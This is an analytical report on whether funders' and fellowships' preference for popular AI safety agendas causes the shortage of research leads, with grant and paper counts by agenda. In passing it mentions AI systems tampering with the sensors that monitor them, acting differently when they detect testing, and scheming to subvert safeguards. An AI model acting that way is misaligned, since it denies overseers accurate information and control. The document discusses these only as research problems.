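# Agenda conformity as a barrier to new alignment research leads

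## Research leads, agendas and two explanations for the shortage

AI safety is research aimed at keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because they pursue goals nobody intended. Universities, charities and safety teams at AI companies do this work, and private donors fund much of it. In interviews in late 2025, organisations in the field told MATS Research, which runs a training fellowship, that they lacked senior researchers who could supervise others and set a direction.

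Agenda conformity is one proposed cause of the shortage of research leads. On this account, funders and employers back a few popular lines of research, so people who would lead something different never get the money or colleagues to do it. The rival account is that most proposals for different research are weak, and funders and employers are right to refuse them.

### What a research lead does

A research lead chooses the questions of a research programme and directs others in working on them. Shah's *FAQ* (2021), a page of career advice, used an early version of the term to distinguish research leads from research "helpers", who carry out projects that leads propose. Charlie Rogers-Smith built on that advice in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022). Leads, he wrote, add value mainly by choosing and leading good projects, and contributors by executing projects quickly.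 He did not think the two jobs were fully separable. A lead who cannot run an experiment will choose badly, and a contributor has to decide many times a week what to try next, which takes the kind of judgement the field calls "research taste".

FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, advertised for a *Research Lead* (2026) to write an agenda with a "theory of change", an account of how the work would reduce catastrophic risk. The lead then hires and mentors a team to pursue the agenda while still writing code, and can direct grants to outside researchers who extend it. OpenAI's *Technical Lead, Safety Research* advertises a comparable post inside an AI company. The duties include setting goals and milestones for new research directions and personally driving exploratory work to show that an approach is feasible.

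MATS sorts researchers into types, and others now use the names too. A Connector originates agendas, an Iterator runs experiments within an existing agenda, and an Amplifier manages people and communicates results. The job of research lead doesn't correspond to a single type. An experienced Iterator can lead a team on an established agenda, and anyone who leads a large team spends much of the week on an Amplifier's work. So "we need more leads" may mean several things, and the dispute about conformity mostly concerns Connectors. According to MATS Research, the typical organisation has one Connector, who founded it with a new agenda, and everyone else there iterates.

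### Popular and unorthodox agendas

An agenda is a research programme with a stated problem, a preferred method and a reason to think the work would make AI safer. Interpretability, for example, studies what happens inside a trained AI model, because the model's answers may not reveal what it is computing. One method is to train a "probe", a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and the hope is that developers could use it to catch deception that the answers conceal. Evaluations, another agenda, test what AI models can do and how they behave, for instance whether a model can talk people out of true beliefs, or behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Agent foundations, a third, is mathematical and philosophical work on what goal-directed agents are and how they reason. Its results are mostly definitions and theorems, so experiments correct it less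 than they correct the other two.

An unorthodox programme, also called "heterodox" in the field, is an agenda that at a given time has few researchers, little money and few reviewers who work on it. An agenda can be unorthodox one year and popular five years later without any change in its central idea, and a popular agenda can become unorthodox when its researchers leave. The term is not a judgement of quality, since an unorthodox agenda can be brilliant, mediocre or confused.

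### How people become leads, and who has to agree

A doctorate was long the usual preparation. Rogers-Smith called it the default path in 2022, and Google DeepMind required one at the time for its Research Scientist posts. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, in *AI safety technical research*, tells readers who could get into a top-ten machine learning PhD that it would put them on track to become a lead. The requirement has since loosened in places. FAR.AI, for example, asked for no PhD in 2026. Rogers-Smith's advice to students looking for their first research experience may matter more for unorthodox work. He told them to pick a topic that their supervisor found interesting, because students who pursue their own ideas at that stage usually get little mentorship.

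Most newcomers now enter the field through a fellowship, which offers a few months of paid research under a mentor. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), an overview of what the field has published about hiring, reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The main programme at MATS lasts twelve weeks, and fellows join "streams" that each follow a research agenda under one or more mentors (MATS, *Frequently asked questions*).

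About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, according to MATS's (2026) analysis of its own selection process. Language models graded the first two stages. About 600 people reached the third, where each stream reviewed and ranked its own applicants, and MATS made about 120 offers. A fellow who wants to stay on for six or twelve months needs a strong project and their mentor's endorsement. MATS also selects the mentors, relying on ratings from outside advisors.

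A fellow therefore starts by working on someone else's research agenda. This is a sensible apprenticeship for most people, but it is awkward for someone whose programme no mentor shares, because there may be no stream to apply to.

A personal grant pays an individual to do research without an employer, so the researcher needs a grantmaker's agreement rather than a mentor's. The Long-Term Future Fund was a well-known source of these grants from 2017. Its parent organisation, EA Funds, counts more than 820 grants to individuals and organisations, worth just under $35 million. The fund announced its closure in August 2026, and EA Funds has replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which takes applications from anyone and typically gives less than $150,000.

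At Lightcone Commons, which opened in July 2026, evaluators rank projects by priority, funders choose which evaluators to trust and how much, and nobody can block a grant that somebody else wants to make. An applicant therefore needs to persuade only one evaluator, provided that a funder backs that evaluator's judgement. In *Lightcone Commons* (2026), Oliver Habryka, who runs it, wrote that he expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million. The process is adapted from one that the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses, whose 2025 round had twelve evaluators acting on behalf of a single funder, Jaan Tallinn.

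Most philanthropic money for AI safety, however, probably comes from a single funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which often invites proposals through published calls. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) listed research areas with eligibility criteria and suggested projects. Applicants first sent an expression of interest, which the grants directory Granted AI puts at 300 words, and those whose pitch looked promising then wrote a full proposal. One group of areas, "alternative approaches", covered new alignment agendas, so unorthodox work was not excluded. But such a short first pitch suits ideas the reader already knows.

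Someone can also become a lead within an existing organisation. At Google DeepMind in 2022, even a research engineer could lead a project after convincing a manager and collaborators that it was worth pursuing. Outsiders applying directly for lead roles face a harder test. OpenAI looks for people who have already led large research efforts. At FAR.AI, candidates submit a statement of research direction and a portfolio, give a talk to the research staff, work a five-day paid trial and supply references before a panel decides. The process takes about 50 hours of a candidate's time. FAR.AI lists the areas where it wants leads, including applied interpretability and evaluations, and has an open track called "Bring Your Own Agenda" for senior researchers with a different research vision.

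In May 2022, Rogers-Smith knew of only one organisation that hired contributors for theoretical work, the Alignment Research Center, so nearly everyone else who wanted to do theory had to start as a lead. MATS now has a theory track, where some aspiring theorists can learn before leading.

The remaining route is to found an organisation. MATS reports that about 10% of its alumni have co-founded one, including Apollo Research and Timaeus. A founder may first need a place in an incubator, which helps people set up organisations, and then needs a funder for the pilot. EA Funds observes that a first grant of only $25,000 often decides whether a pilot runs. Growth requires larger funders, but Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, complained in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that grantmakers had sometimes deliberately held back the growth of new organisations. Founding an organisation also does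 little to avoid the other barriers, because incubators and funders want credibility, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that people usually earn it in the ordinary research pipeline.

### The two explanations

The conformity explanation is that good unorthodox leads go unsupported because funders and employers prefer popular agendas. This could happen even if every reviewer were honest, able and open to new ideas. Most reviewers built their careers on the popular agendas and know them best, and an unfamiliar programme takes far longer to judge. Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund, conceded something close to this in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). He wrote that grantmakers rarely have deep models of an area without many years of experience in it, which makes it hard for them to gain conviction in promising but overlooked or "low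 status" ideas.

A busy reviewer who isn't convinced by a proposal rejects it. The applicant then has no results to show the next reviewer and no well-known colleague to vouch for the work, so each rejection makes the next more likely. MATS Research found that employers in this field learn more from a trusted reference than from publications. The people who are accepted become approvers themselves, as mentors, references or, like FAR.AI's leads, grantmakers for their own agendas. This process would produce two kinds of error: novelty penalties, where a proposal scores lower than an equally good one because it is unfamiliar, and false rejections, where reviewers refuse a proposal that would have proved valuable.

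The quality explanation is that unorthodox leads go unsupported because most of their proposals are weak. Starting an agenda is harder than extending one. The proposer has to find a real problem, a method relevant to it and a plausible path from success to safer AI. A mistake about any of these can make years of competent work useless. In theoretical research, the proposer may never discover the mistake, because experiments provide so little feedback. Popularity can also be evidence of merit. Researchers tend to move towards work that is making progress, so an agenda may have few followers because capable people examined it and left.

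Supporting a weak programme also takes senior researchers' time away from stronger ones. Even EA Funds, which set up its new fund to back early and speculative projects, expects most of the grants to return little or nothing. A defender of the quality explanation can admit that reviewers make some false rejections but argue that these are too few to account for the shortage of leads. The defender can also point to FAR.AI's open track as a sign that good outsiders have somewhere to go.

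The two explanations lead to different expectations about four kinds of evidence. One kind comes from setting money aside for unorthodox work, either through a reserved budget or through a golden ticket, which lets one reviewer fund a proposal the rest of the panel would refuse.

| Evidence | Conformity explanation | Quality explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rates | Unorthodox applicants do worse than applicants with equally good proposals on popular agendas | The gap disappears among proposals of equal quality |
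| Reasons for refusal | Reviewers cite poor fit, unfamiliarity or the lack of anyone able to judge | Reviewers name specific faults, and specialists in the same programme agree with them |
| Later success of refused people | Many produce work that others take up, once they find support elsewhere | Few do, even with support |
| Results of money set aside | New leads emerge, and others adopt their agendas about as often as those of ordinary grantees | Few strong applicants come forward, and others adopt little of what they produce |

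Raw acceptance rates cannot show which explanation is right, because unorthodox applicants would do worse under either. The comparison has to be between applicants of equal quality, and the people best placed to measure quality are often the same reviewers whose judgement is in question. Applicants' later success is also hard to interpret. If a rejected applicant gives up and takes an ordinary job, there is no record of what their research would have achieved, and those who find funding elsewhere were probably stronger than the average rejected applicant. And if valuable agendas are rare under any system, a small scheme with reserved money could easily produce none, even if conformity is a real barrier.

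Both explanations can be true. Most unorthodox proposals may be weak, and reviewers who can't identify the good ones may reject nearly all of them. Most of those decisions would be right, but the field would still lose some future leads. The relative importance of the two explanations may also vary by institution. A fellowship could turn people away because no mentor shares their agenda, while a grantmaker could turn the same people away because their plan is flawed. Part of the shortage may be unrelated to agendas. Kidd blames status and pay, which he thinks draw people who could build organisations into research posts instead.

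## The arguments for each explanation

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made a much-discussed case for the conformity explanation in his December 2024 essay *The Field of AI Alignment*. He accused most of the field of "streetlighting", a term from a joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park and looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Wentworth has a stake in the argument, since he has his own agenda, natural abstractions. It is a theoretical programme that starts from the guess that very different minds converge on the same basic concepts.

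The essay mixes several arguments, and readers have tended to accept or reject all of them. This is unfortunate because the argument about selection is much better than the others and doesn't depend on them.

### How selection favours easy problems

Wentworth imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who have just finished computer science degrees and each get a fellowship or a short grant. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. Bob spends his on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a human judges who is right.

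By the end, Alice understands why her problem is hard. She correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to governance work. In other versions of the story, she carries on until she burns out, or her funders notice that she has produced nothing and stop paying. Bob has small but tangible results and a feeling of progress, so he continues and his funders renew his grant. His results are easy to see, even though their effect on safety is hard to measure. If this happens across a whole field, most of the people who remain will be working on easy problems.

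An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose 100 people start on easy problems and 100 on hard ones, and all must renew their funding every six months. At each renewal, 90% of those on easy problems have results to show and keep their funding, against 40% of those on hard problems. After two years, 66 people are still working on easy problems and about 3 on hard ones. The real decline would be less steep, since someone who has produced one result is more likely to produce another, but even a modest difference at each renewal compounds.

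No one in this story behaves badly, since the funders respond to honest reports and Alice is sensible to leave. Wentworth also points out that the easy problems aren't necessarily the wrong ones. He argues only that an agenda's merit can't be inferred from its popularity. Defenders of the quality explanation often say that researchers move towards work that is making progress. Wentworth can agree, and add that they would do so whether or not the progress mattered.

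However, this argument doesn't fully support the conformity explanation. Alice had no foothold on her problem, so everybody was right to reject her. For the conformity explanation to hold, there must be people who look just like Alice after six months but would have succeeded after five years.

Such people have existed in other sciences. In the discussion under the essay, one commenter cited Darwin and Einstein, who both went years without publishable results on their main question. Another concluded that funders will struggle to decide whom to support if good work can look like nothing for years. Longer grants would help someone like Einstein, but they would also pay for many people like Alice. A commenter who defended MATS against another's criticisms still wanted some fellows to have a year or two to explore without a six-month grant deadline. No one knows how many late successes this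 would produce, and the selection argument doesn't include an estimate.

### Labs, flinching and recruitment

Wentworth describes a special case of selection inside AI companies. In his hypothetical, a chief executive named Sam wants to win the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). He also needs a safety strategy, perhaps for political cover and perhaps out of real concern. He consults two safety thinkers, Eliezer and Paul, who clearly represent Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center. Eliezer's view implies that nobody can race to AGI safely, while Paul's view, read generously, might allow it. Sam adopts Paul's view, but the version that spreads through his company is more favorable to racing than anything Paul believes.

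This filter depends on a researcher's conclusions, so it could exclude someone with an excellent record. A company might turn down a lead whose programme, however good, implies that the company should slow down. Wentworth tells a story about this but offers no evidence about any actual hiring decision. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and one of the essay's harshest critics, reviewing it about a year later, granted that labs have real incentives to believe alignment is easy. The filter would affect jobs at AI companies more than grants from charities.

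Wentworth doesn't think selection explains everything, because he sees newcomers drift towards easy problems before anyone can select them. He calls this "flinching away". His example is Carol, who is also interested in eliciting latent knowledge. She notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it, which would hide the failures researchers need to learn from. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, but she sees no way to start, and within seconds she is back to thinking about something easier.

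Carol may justify her work afterwards by adding an assumption that removes the difficulty, saying that she is only aiming for marginal progress, or leaving the hard part to future AI systems. Wentworth thinks that most often she doesn't consider the matter at all, because her friends treat her work as useful.

If this explanation is right, the records of funders and fellowships will understate conformity, because Carol never writes the unorthodox proposal that they could reject. The explanation is also very hard to test. Wentworth says that a researcher argued out of one rationalisation will promptly find another. On that view, a good defence of one's own work looks the same as a rationalisation.

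Several commenters doubted that flinching happens much. One observed that researchers gain status by pointing out a new difficulty, such as sensor tampering. This commenter knew many people at Redwood Research, METR and the Alignment Research Center, three safety non-profits, and thought that about 90% of the alignment researchers in that circle were doing work that looked good in terms of the main problem. The commenter argued that these researchers were able and cared about the outcome, so they would want to know if their work were obviously irrelevant, and would probably have worked it out. This is one person's opinion of friends, and the commenter allowed that academia or MATS might be different. It is still evidence about real organisations, which the invented example of Carol is not.

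Wentworth replied that when he explains to people why their direction is insufficient, they usually accept that the problem exists and then tell him that the research is still a valuable part of some larger solution. He sees this as a rationalisation, but it could equally be a correct description of how large problems get solved, and nothing in the exchange shows which it is.

His explanation of how the field got here is the weakest part of the essay. He blames recruitment through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good. He says the clubs attract fairly typical science undergraduates, who don't know enough to get started on the hard problems. He would rather recruit people with about the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, because they can use methods from a wide range of applied mathematics, and he would let them form a community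 largely separate from the present field. The credential itself doesn't matter to him, and he has only an undergraduate degree. He cites the people at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, as a model.

The critical reviewer said Wentworth was simply wrong about several things, including the technical background of MATS fellows. According to MATS figures that a commenter gave at the time, only about 20% of fellows in the previous four or so programmes were undergraduates, and about half of those accepted were working professionals. Student groups were the sixth most common source of applicants, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, online courses, the forum LessWrong and 80,000 Hours. MATS is only part of the field, but it was one of the two programmes that Wentworth sent Alice and Bob to.

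The recruitment claim is also hard to reconcile with the conformity explanation. If most newcomers lack the skill to make progress on hard problems, most of their proposals about those problems will be weak and funders are right to refuse them, as the quality explanation holds. Wentworth wants the field to be more receptive to unorthodox programmes, but by his own account, being more receptive to the people now applying would achieve little.

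### Does popular work miss the real problem?

Selection can explain why researchers in a field concentrate on easy problems, but Wentworth needs a separate premise to conclude that those problems are the wrong ones. His premise is that most popular work does nothing about the difficulties likely to prove fatal. He says he mostly takes this as given and isn't trying to persuade anyone who disagrees. For the argument, he refers readers to a series of his own posts and a 2022 essay by Nate Soares, who was then running MIRI.

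Soares's essay is based on his prediction of a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's capabilities start to generalise far beyond its training, but whatever kept it well behaved in training does not generalise with them. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to reproduce, but once they became clever enough, they invented birth control. He goes through about a dozen plans for making AI safe and asks whether each would still work after the turn.

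One plan is to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people can ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares objects that this assumes a solution to the hard part, because nobody knows how to keep a highly capable system aimed at any chosen goal. He would consider it an enormous advance to build an AI that reliably kept maximising the amount of diamond in the universe, and diamond is far easier to define than truth. He has a similar objection to eliciting latent knowledge. A second system that learns to decode the AI's thoughts during training could stop working just as the AI begins to invent its own concepts.

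He concluded that most newcomers were pursuing goals that overlapped little with the hard problem, so even complete success wouldn't help much. But he also wrote that he was summarising his views and not trying to argue for them in full, and most of his opponents appear in imaginary dialogues that he never showed them. Wentworth's premise rests partly on his essay, so anyone who doubts that the sharp left turn will happen has been given little reason to accept the premise.

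Soares and Wentworth are both sharp critics of popular alignment work, but neither condemns all of it. Soares exempted interpretability, one of the most popular agendas in AI safety, and wanted more people in it, though he thought its researchers were aiming too low. Wentworth said in the discussion that interpretability might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have. A high share of researchers in interpretability would therefore be evidence of crowding, but these two wouldn't take it as evidence that those researchers had chosen the wrong agenda.

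The critical reviewer argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation by tractability. The value of working on a problem is roughly the value of solving it multiplied by the chance of making progress. A fairly important problem with good odds can therefore be a better choice than a crucial one with almost none. In the streetlight analogy, it can be reasonable for the drunk to search under the light if there is some chance that the keys are there. This reply is right about how to choose problems, and Wentworth agrees on that point, but it assumes that solving the popular, tractable ones is worth something, whereas his premise is that it usually isn't.

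Leo Gao, an AI researcher, made a different objection, that a large number of bad papers doesn't show that a field is making no progress. Gao said that most of the work in most fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway. Gao thought that at least 90% of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, contributed nothing to general intelligence, and yet AI capabilities had advanced alarmingly fast.

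Wentworth accepted that, but said he was complaining about which work succeeds. He thought the most successful ideas in alignment were the poor ones. Gao answered that this had been true of AI capabilities as well. Academics had looked down on simply making models bigger because it wasn't novel, and had hardly noticed the paper that set out the scaling laws for language models.

Gao meant this example as reassurance, and it is somewhat reassuring, since a field can apparently survive when popular opinion is wrong about which research is valuable. But it also supports Wentworth's argument. Academics misjudged a valuable programme, which went ahead because companies were willing to pay for it, and unorthodox alignment programmes usually have no such funder.

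Another of Soares's arguments for unorthodox work doesn't require popular work to be worthless. He doubted that natural abstractions would succeed, but said he would start to think the odds were favourable if he could say the same about a hundred fairly uncorrelated agendas, with two hundred people pursuing them. Suppose each agenda has a 2% chance of success. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. If the agendas share a hidden flaw, so that they all succeed or all fail, it is still 2%. A funder who judges the proposals one at a time may reject all hundred as probable failures, even when funding the whole collection would be an excellent bet. It is unclear how independent unorthodox agendas are, since many come from a small circle of people who read each other's work.

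### The case for refusing most new agendas

The quality explanation relies heavily on the lack of feedback in theoretical work. A researcher who trains a probe to detect deception may find out within days that it doesn't work, but a researcher with a new definition of agency may prove theorems for years without learning whether they apply to any real AI.

Critics of agent foundations object especially to its assumptions, such as unlimited computing power or a clean boundary between the agent and the world. Defenders reply that every mathematical science, including machine learning theory, studies idealised limits. They are right that the assumptions are respectable, but that doesn't show whether a programme is making progress towards its goal. Some theorists answer that hard thinking is a kind of feedback, because you can tell when an idea makes sense. This may catch confusion, but it is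 much less likely to reveal that a clear, consistent idea is about the wrong thing.

One reason few new ideas survive scrutiny is that theorists disagree about what the hard parts of alignment are. Christiano once published a 27-point list of his disagreements with Yudkowsky, a fellow founding figure of the field. Where accounts of the problem conflict, most of them must be wrong, at least in part. Somebody who faithfully follows a wrong one can spend years on a question that doesn't matter, which Alice avoided by giving up after a few months. One commenter guessed that persevering with wrong accounts had historically harmed alignment research about as much as streetlighting had.

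The champions of unorthodox work also judge proposals harshly. Soares thought that most of the plans he examined missed the hard problem or tried to avoid it. When Gao listed four kinds of research that might plausibly lead somewhere, Wentworth called all four basically useless for aligning an AI much smarter than people, at least in any form he had seen. Theorists criticise each other too. The reviewer noted that the ILIAD crowd was split over Wentworth's essay, and that one member, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, had accused him of not bothering to understand the work he attacked. When even these people reject most of what they read, a funder who does the same isn't necessarily following fashion. But they reject different proposals from the ones funders reject, so their harshness is evidence that most proposals are weak, not that funders reject the right ones.

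Weak work also takes up time that other people could use better. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), staff at Coefficient Giving described their own capacity to evaluate and develop projects as the scarce resource. They had just extended the deadline for joining their team because too few people had applied. Mentors are similarly limited, with room for only a few fellows each. A fellow with an unfamiliar research programme needs more help, and the mentor is less able to give it. If the programme turns out to be weak, it will have taken a place from a fellow with a good project on a familiar agenda.

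The same grantmakers also reported evidence that fits the quality explanation less well. Much of their success in building large new organisations had come from people outside their immediate networks, and they thought that more time spent searching would produce more founders. So there were capable people whom the usual channels had not brought in. These people needn't be unorthodox, though, since someone whom no grantmaker has met can still found an organisation that runs conventional evaluations.

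### A worked example with invented numbers

The unorthodox work that funders did support can't settle the argument. Even if most of it is poor, that doesn't establish the quality explanation, as the following example with invented numbers shows.

Reviewers receive 100 proposals on popular agendas, 25 of them strong, and 100 unorthodox proposals, 5 of them strong. They pass 80% of the strong popular proposals and 10% of the weak ones. They are warier of the unorthodox proposals, and pass 40% of the strong ones and 5% of the weak ones. The last column of the table shows what would happen if they treated unorthodox proposals the same way as popular ones.

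| | Popular | Unorthodox | Unorthodox, if treated like popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong proposals out of 100 | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Strong proposals funded | 20 | 2 | 4 |
| Weak proposals funded | 7.5 | 4.75 | 9.5 |
| Strong share of funded proposals | 73% | 30% | 30% |
| Strong proposals refused | 5 of 25 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

In this example, unorthodox proposals are worse on average, but reviewers also refused 60% of the strong ones, compared with only 20% of the strong popular proposals. Someone who inspects only the funded work doesn't see these refusals. They find that 73% of the popular projects are strong, compared with 30% of the unorthodox ones, and could easily conclude, wrongly, that reviewers were if anything too generous to unorthodox proposals.

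The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once we have seen its effect. Let *p* be the share of proposals that are strong, *s* the share of strong proposals that reviewers pass, and *w* the share of weak proposals that they pass. Then:

strong share of funded proposals = *p* × *s* / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *w*)

For the unorthodox proposals this is 0.05 × 0.4 / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.05), or about 0.30.

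The rule is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that a funded proposal is strong equal the odds that any given proposal is strong, *p* / (1 − *p*), multiplied by *s* / *w*. For a given *p*, the strong share therefore depends only on the ratio of the two pass rates. Reviewers who pass 80% of strong proposals and 10% of weak ones have a ratio of 8, and so do reviewers who pass 40% and 5%. This is why the last two columns of the table have the same strong share, although the wary reviewers reject three of the five strong proposals and the even-handed reviewers reject one.

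The quality of funded unorthodox work can also vary while the number of false rejections stays the same. Suppose reviewers pass 40% of the strong unorthodox proposals, and so reject three of the five. If they also pass 10% of the weak ones, 17% of the funded work is strong, but if they pass only 1% of the weak ones, 68% is strong.

So even where funded unorthodox work is poor, its quality can't show which of the two explanations is right. Deciding between them requires the false rejection rate (1 − *s*), the share of strong unorthodox proposals that reviewers reject. Nobody can calculate this rate from the funded projects alone, because they don't include the rejected proposals.

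Raw acceptance rates don't show whether reviewers are biased against unorthodox proposals either. In the example, reviewers fund about 7% of these proposals but would fund 13.5% if they were even-handed. An observer who sees only the 7% can't tell that it is too low.

A high false rejection rate wouldn't prove that funders should change. To recover two more strong proposals, the reviewers in the example would have to fund 6.75 more proposals in all. If weak projects yield nothing, this is worthwhile only when a strong project is worth more than about 3.4 times the average cost of a project, including mentors' and reviewers' time. Someone who thinks one good agenda could transform the field will readily accept that trade, but someone who thinks even a strong agenda is only slightly better than the work it displaces will not.

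The number of independent funders matters too. Suppose a second funder, with the same pass rates, considers everything the first refused. If the two judge independently, the expected number of strong unorthodox proposals that both refuse falls from 3 to 1.8. If they rely on the same advisers and references, it stays near 3. A field with many funders could therefore lose about as many unorthodox leads as a field with one.

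Estimating the false rejection rate requires looking at the refused proposals or running experiments on the reviewers. Both methods need a judgement of quality that doesn't come from those reviewers. Such a judgement is hard to find in AI safety, because the disagreement between Wentworth and his critics is largely about what counts as a strong proposal.

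## Counts of money, papers and people by agenda

Supporters of the conformity explanation often claim that funders favour interpretability and evaluations and leave little for anything else. This should be possible to check, because grants, papers and jobs are much easier to count than rejected proposals. The counts show that one funder provides most of the philanthropic money. They are far less clear about which agendas the money supports, and two counts differ more than tenfold on the same funder's spending on evaluations.

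### How concentrated the funders are

Coefficient Giving's public grants for 2025 totaled about $400 million, according to a summer 2026 digest of AI safety funders. No other funder listed gave more than about $60 million.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1,000M |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | $60M | $350M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M |
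| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit | $30M | $100M |
| Schmidt Sciences, a science foundation | $10M | $20M |
| OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that part-owns OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20M |
| Four smaller funders together | about $20M | about $20M |

These figures add up to about $555 million for 2025, of which Coefficient Giving's share is 72%. Many of them are guesses. For instance, the Longview figure for 2026 is double the amount for the first half of the year. The figures also count some money twice, such as when Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes small grants of its own. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports other causes besides AI, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classifies about 86% of the money from the fund's 89 grants as AI funding.

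Coefficient Giving committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building (training people and building up institutions), according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Its share is still 69% if that figure replaces the $400 million. The share should fall to about 56% in 2026 if the OpenAI Foundation and Longview give as much as the digest expects, even though Coefficient Giving's own spending will more than double. It committed $352 million in August alone.

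This concentration of funding probably matters more for growing a programme than for starting one. Coefficient Giving's average public grant in 2025 was about $1.8 million. Manifund, where individual regrantors make their own decisions, made 234 grants that averaged about $26,000. A researcher can ask several funders for a few months' salary to try an odd idea, but has far fewer options for hiring ten people.

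A single dominant funder can also reject good work for reasons unrelated to novelty. Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing many proposals, even good ones, to concentrate on its most important bets. It would therefore reject some good proposals even if its grantmakers had no preference among agendas.

The digest leaves out governments and AI companies, so Coefficient Giving's share of all spending on AI safety is well below 70%. A separate public dataset records $764 million in grants and programme budgets from 2005 to June 2026. About $339 million of that came from governments, most of it in 2023 or later.

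### What the grants paid for

That dataset also divides the money by agenda. It lists 323 events in the history of AI safety, including 79 grants, and its compiler assigned most grants to a single research direction.

The largest category is field-building, which is not a research agenda. It received $326 million, including fellowships, regranting funds and some large government programmes. Another $84 million has no specific direction, mostly because donors reported mixed totals. So more than half of the money can't be traced to any agenda.

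Interpretability received only $1.04 million in grants, although researchers posted 657 preprints on it in 2025 alone. The compiler calculated how many papers each direction would have if it produced the field's average number of papers per dollar. Interpretability had about 37 times that many. If these figures were right, the claim that funders favour interpretability would be false.

The dataset's total of $1.04 million over more than a decade is too low to be right as an estimate of what interpretability costs. Interpretability organisations other than Anthropic had about 80 people, according to a 2025 staff count. At a modest $100,000 each, they would cost $8 million a year.

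Much of the missing money comes from sources the compiler didn't count as interpretability grants. AI companies pay their own researchers. Investors put $50 million into Goodfire, an interpretability company, which the dataset records separately because investors expect a return. Charities often give general support, which an organisation can spend as it likes. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that the institute obtained that sum in 2025 from funders including Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences. FAR.AI works on interpretability, evaluations and other subjects, so nobody can assign the money to one agenda without knowing how it was split.

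When a compiler does assign general support to an agenda, the result can also mislead. Redwood Research received about $32 million between 2021 and 2023 from Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, a charity that collapsed in 2022. The dataset files this under AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to subvert their safeguards. But most of the money came before Redwood set out its control agenda in 2023, so the funders were backing a team that chose the agenda later.

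Evaluations received about $97 million, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025. Roughly $76 million of that is budgets for government bodies in Canada, Australia, the European Union and the United States. The Canadian budget covers five years and the Australian budget covers four. Funding for the British government's taskforce is counted under field-building, although the institute that grew out of the taskforce is one of the world's largest employers of evaluators. Counting that funding under evaluations would greatly increase the total.

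Another $9.2 million came from the AI Safety Fund, set up by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The dataset counts all of it as evaluations. However, the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* includes a project to detect disguised biological threats and another to build monitors for scheming AI agents, neither of which is an evaluation in the usual sense. The announcement also shows how calls for proposals shape the totals, since people could win grants only for the subjects the fund had requested, which were biosecurity, cybersecurity, agent evaluation and synthetic content.

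An older breakdown of Open Philanthropy's technical grants shows the same effect. About two-thirds of the 2024 money it covered went to evaluations, mainly because of one call for proposals. The grants database listed about $28 million in technical grants that year, so evaluations would have received around $19 million. The 2005–2026 dataset lists only $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy for evaluations.

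Even the total for 2024 depends on what is counted. Open Philanthropy reported about $50 million for technical work, and under its new name it now reports $168 million for technical safety, security and field-building combined. The two-thirds figure fairly describes one set of grants in one year, but it is a poor guide to 2026, when the budget is several times larger and the biggest grant has gone to a programme with a large theoretical component.

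The foundations and strategy category includes agent foundations, forecasting and broad philosophical work on global risk. Excluding grants, it had about six recorded events in 2005–2013 and about five in 2024–2026. Its share of events fell from 67% to 6% mainly because the total rose from 9 to 82. The compiler also searched recent years much more thoroughly than early ones, so the events are not a representative sample of what happened.

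### What researchers publish

Papers are easier to sort than grants because each one has a subject. One project used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at the three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, from 2019 to 2026. Based on titles and abstracts, it classified 2,328 of them as AI safety papers. Their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, not yet counting that year's NeurIPS.

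| Subject | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1% |
| Control | 9 | 0.4% |
| Eight other subjects* | 176 | 8% |

*Including monitoring, multi-agent safety and the study of scheming.

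Interpretability has the most papers, with more than twenty for every one on agent foundations. Evaluations alone have a small share, but evaluations and red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find out what it will do wrong, together make up 15% of the papers.

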